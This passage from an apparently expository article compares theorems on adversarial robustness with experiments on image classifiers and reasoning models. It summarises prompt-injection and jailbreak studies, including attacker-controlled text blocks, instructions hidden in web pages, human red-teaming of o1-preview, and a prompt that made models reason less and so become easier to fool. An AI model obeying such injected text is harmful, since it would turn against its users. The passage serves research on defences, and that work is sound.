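3. If it shows tails, run the inference phase on the input and flag it whenever the answer differs from $f(x)$.

If the active defence detects an attack by its flags, the new defence detects it too, with half the difference in flag rates. Suppose instead that the active defence answers all but 1% of the attacker's inputs correctly, and that $f$ and the inference phase each err on 1% of natural inputs. If $f$ errs on 40% of the attacker's inputs, their answers differ on at least 39% of the attacker's inputs but at most 2% of natural ones. The coin halves this gap of at least 37 percentage points, so the new defence's flag rates differ by at least 18.5 points. So either $f$ makes few errors on the attacker's inputs or the flag rates reveal the attack, as the definition of a fixed defence requires.

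Comparing answers can fail when a task has many valid ones, as the running-time task does. Given an input of level 1, the published model in the example returns the state at level $10^7$ and the inference phase returns the state at level 2. Both are valid, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. If the input is unencrypted, the defender can check the level and proof of each answer instead. It can run the same check under the encryption when the input is encrypted, but it can't read the encrypted result.

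Only the converted defence's answers are "fixed". It still runs the inference phase on each input to decide whether to flag it, so the conversion doesn't show that computing after the input arrives is useless for classification.

### Experiments on reasoning models

Attempts to use such computation in practice began with image classifiers. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022), the evaluation mentioned earlier, found no significant improvement on fixed models and showed that some of the defences weakened the model they were supposed to protect.

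Reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, have given better results. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, worked on each prompt, without training them against the attacks. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model output 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. When the attacker filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour, longer blocks succeeded more often, but for any fixed length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning had the same effect in most tests where the attacker hid instructions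 in a web page.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced:

| Reasoning effort (1 is lowest) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

More reasoning roughly doubled the work of finding an attack, but people still found attacks at every level of reasoning. The extra reasoning gave little or no protection when an automated attacker could rephrase a harmful request until it was unclear whether answering would break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues also found a prompt that made the models reason less, which made them easier to fool, though it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

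Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated some of this with 12 open models. They set the length of the reasoning directly by cutting it off or prompting the model to continue. When the reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments), the model QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%.

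The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues counted harmful text anywhere in the reasoning as a failure. By this measure, the robustness of another model, R1-Qwen-14B, to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. They argue that every extra token adds another chance of failure. If each token has a 0.01% chance of revealing a secret, a chain of 100 tokens reveals it about 1% of the time and a chain of 16,000 tokens about 80% of the time. This matters for secrets and dangerous instructions if the attacker can read the reasoning, but less for injected instructions, where the attacker usually cares only about the final output. Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. In a test with simulated tools, one model's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% with longer reasoning.

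Images are harder to protect. In tests by Zaremba and colleagues, extra reasoning reduced the success rate of altered images only from 46% to 39%, as McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. They propose that extra computation helps to the extent that training has covered inputs like the attacked ones.

To test this, they told three models to ignore any text in an image, while an attacker with full access to each model altered the image to make the model output a chosen sentence. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is further from producing the sentence. For a model with heavy adversarial training, the instruction raised the loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. For a model with lighter adversarial training, the instruction made almost no difference (7.0 and 7.2), and for a model with none, the attack succeeded despite the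 instruction. Each figure is the average of only two runs. In a separate experiment, longer reasoning helped a larger model much more after McDonald and colleagues made its image encoder robust.

### How far the theorem applies to these models

Gluch and colleagues present their theorem as formal evidence that more computation at answer time can improve robustness, in line with the results of Zaremba and colleagues. The theorem proves that this is possible in principle, but some of Zaremba and colleagues' clearest results come from arithmetic tests. Each problem in those tests has one correct number, so they count as classification, for which the theorem gives no separation.

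Some of the exceptions fall outside the theorem's assumptions. The function $h$ determines exactly which answers are valid, but people often disagree about whether an answer to a rephrased harmful request breaks a policy. The inference phase is a circuit of fixed size, so no input can reduce its work the way the prompt of Zaremba and colleagues did. The attacker also moves only once and never sees the inference phase run, so the theorem doesn't cover the leaks that Wu and colleagues measured.

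The results of McDonald and colleagues differ most from the running-time task. Their models gain from extra computation only if training has already made them fairly robust, because the same network does the reasoning. In the running-time task, the inference phase ignores the trained model and would work just as well without training. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether any task requires a robust defender to reuse its trained model when it answers.

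## What do these theorems say about classifiers in use?

The attack-or-defence theorem covers every learnable classification task, so in principle it covers the classifiers people use. But its assumptions differ from practice in several ways, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about any particular classifier.

### The assumptions compared with practice

Standard tests of image classifiers allow only small changes to a test image, whereas the theorem's attacker may send any input that passes for natural. A good score on such a test is therefore not evidence of a defence in the theorem's sense. The theorem's attacker more closely resembles someone who writes a web page that an AI agent will read. But an agent can respond correctly to a page in many ways, and nobody has proved an attack-or-defence theorem for tasks with many right answers.

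The small-change tests also assume that an image keeps its label after it is changed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed attacked images to people and estimated that about 10% no longer fit their original labels. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. The theorem avoids this problem by using a labelling that covers every possible input, but nobody can write down such a labelling for photographs.

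The information that a circuit can have built in also makes the theorem hard to apply to photographs. If some circuit of moderate size labels every tiny photograph exactly as a careful person would, a defender with that circuit built in never errs, but this doesn't help anyone who doesn't know the circuit. Drawing the task at random rules out such trivial answers, and Gluch and colleagues describe the distribution over tasks as the learner's prior knowledge. But photographs come with only one labelling, so someone would first have to specify which other tasks might have been drawn.

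The theorem is also asymptotic, so it applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and it gives no minimum length. It guarantees that either the attack or the defence exists for at least half of all input lengths. Even if an attack exists at half of all lengths, it may not exist at 24,576 bits, the length of a CIFAR-10 image.

At realistic error rates the guarantees are weak. For a two-label task that a model can learn to 1% error, the constants of Gluch and colleagues give one of the following:

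- an attack that makes every small defender err on at least 10% of its inputs, and changes the defender's flag rate by less than 1 percentage point
- a defence against which every small attacker either causes errors on fewer than 25% of its inputs or changes the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points

If the defence flags about half of natural inputs, it takes something like 400 million inputs to notice a change of 0.005 points.

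As far as anyone knows, photographs contain no hidden ciphertexts. It would therefore be surprising if an attacker no larger than the classifiers it targets could defeat all of them, because that would yield an EFID pair made of ordinary photographs. The much larger attackers from the equilibrium argument don't need ciphertexts.

The supply of data differs too. The theorem's parties can draw as many fresh labelled samples as they can read, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, and their analysis suggests that flaws in such images limit how robust a model can become, however many are used.

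### Does a defender need T² against T?

Głuch and colleagues turn the quadratic gap into a rule of thumb. They write that if an attacker has a computational budget of $T$, a budget of $T^2$ is enough for the defender, up to constant factors, whenever a defence exists under their assumptions. If a procedure with that budget fails, they take this as evidence that the task has a transferable attack.

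The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed, an attacker with a budget of $10^{15}$ operations needs one chip for about half a second. The rule gives the defender a budget of $10^{30}$ operations against this attacker.

No one has trained a model on that scale. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train the language model Grok 4, which is 2,000 times too few. A commentator on the forum LessWrong guesses, in *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, that the largest models of 2026 used about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$, still nearly 800 times too few. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips and would need about 23 years at full rated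 speed for a run of the required size. Conversely, a defender with Grok 4's training budget would match only an attacker with $2.2 \times 10^{13}$ operations, or about a hundredth of a second on one chip.

The constant factors make this much worse. The defence in the proof is a long list of circuits, each as large as the attacker, and the formula for the list's length gives a total size of about

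$$512\,T^2 \ln(3T^2) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{34} \quad \text{for } T = 10^{15},$$

which is 36,000 times $T^2$. The later theorem of Gluch and colleagues needs a finer approximation of the equilibrium, so its list is longer still. The figure also treats an operation as a single gate, although one multiplication takes many gates, so the real total would be higher.

A larger problem is that the rule doesn't follow from the theorem. The public-key task has a defence, but only for a defender with enough time to find the secret key. The attacker in that task has polynomial size $T$, so $T^2$ is also polynomial and isn't enough to find the key if the encryption is secure. In the cut-off task, the rule asks for more than the defender needs, since a few hundred samples are enough to stop an attacker of any size.

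The second half of the rule has a similar weakness. If no defence of size $T^2$ exists, the theorem gives an attacker of size about $T^2$ that beats defenders of size about $T$. In the example, this attacker has $10^{30}$ operations and the defenders have $10^{15}$. The theorem gives no attack for the original attacker, who has half a second on one chip. Even when one procedure fails, other defences of the same size may still work.

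### The best measured results

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which have full access to the model. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the best results as of July 2026:

| Images | Largest allowed change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
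| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | total length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

A change of 8/255 is about 3% of a colour value's range. All four records belong to models that Amini and colleagues published in 2024. The leaderboard has no newer models, so its records did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Before that, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had risen from 44% to 71% in about six years, as Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. Bartoldson and colleagues then reached 74%.

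Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared the robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test.

These records would count as successes by the standard of Głuch and colleagues, which allows up to seven times the natural error on the attacker's inputs. The first model in the table misclassifies 6.4% of natural images and 24.7% of attacked ones, less than four times as many, so it meets this standard against AutoAttack without flagging anything. The ImageNet model misclassifies 21.2% of natural images, and seven times that is more than 100%, so no attack could make it fail. The definition is only meaningful for models with a much lower natural error.

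The scores may be too high, because AutoAttack is not designed for any particular model. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from attacks adapted to one model. The scores cover only one kind of change at a time. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When they counted the worst case over all the attacks, robustness was below random guessing.

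More computation improves robustness, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than $10^{21}$ operations to train their best model, or about $3 \times 10^{12}$ per training image. Most of these went into the ten-step attack run on every image during training. If $T$ is the number of operations in such an attack, the $T^2$ rule gives about $10^{25}$ operations, 10,000 times what they used. They estimate, however, that current methods would need about $10^{30}$ operations to match people on attacked CIFAR-10 images, even with unlimited data. This doesn't contradict the rule, which concerns the best possible circuit of a given size and not one method of training. But by this estimate, a developer who relied on the rule would plan for 100,000 times too little computation.

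### Does observed transfer resemble the theorems' attack?

The adversarial digits of Szegedy and colleagues caused a 20.3% error rate in one other network of a similar kind. With one choice of constants, the theorem of Gluch and colleagues gives an attack with almost the same error rate, 21%, against every circuit within the size bound, whatever its design or training.

There is some evidence that real transfer depends on such similarity. In 2017, Tramèr and others conjectured that if two models are accurate but not robust, adversarial examples built against one also fool the other. They showed that this is false in general and holds only for models of the same class. Głuch and colleagues argue that whether the conjecture holds also depends on the computing power of the attacker and defender.

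The robust models in the table put a rough ceiling on how well any small-change attack can transfer. An attack that fools every defender must also fool the CIFAR-10 record holder. AutoAttack, with full access to that model, raises its error rate on test images only from 6.4% to 24.7%. An attacker that starts from random test images, stays within the same limit and can't see any model is unlikely to do better, unless AutoAttack misses many errors. So on CIFAR-10, no such attack should force an error rate much above 25% on all defenders. For ImageNet, the ceiling is about 38%. These ceilings don't apply to attackers that can make other kinds of changes or send any input they choose.

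The theorem's attack must also go undetected, and detectors often catch real adversarial inputs until the attacker adapts them to the detector. But an adaptive attacker has a large advantage over the theorem's attacker, because it can study one detector and look for inputs that it misses, while the theorem's attacker must evade every detector within the size bound, including any that a defender designs with full knowledge of the attack.

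Successful adaptive attacks are therefore evidence that particular published defences fail, but only indirect evidence that a transferable attack exists. The theorem guarantees a transferable attack only if every possible defence within the size bound fails, and experiments cover only the defences that people have built. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ball and colleagues that proves a related limit on what efficient filters can detect when screening the inputs of language models.
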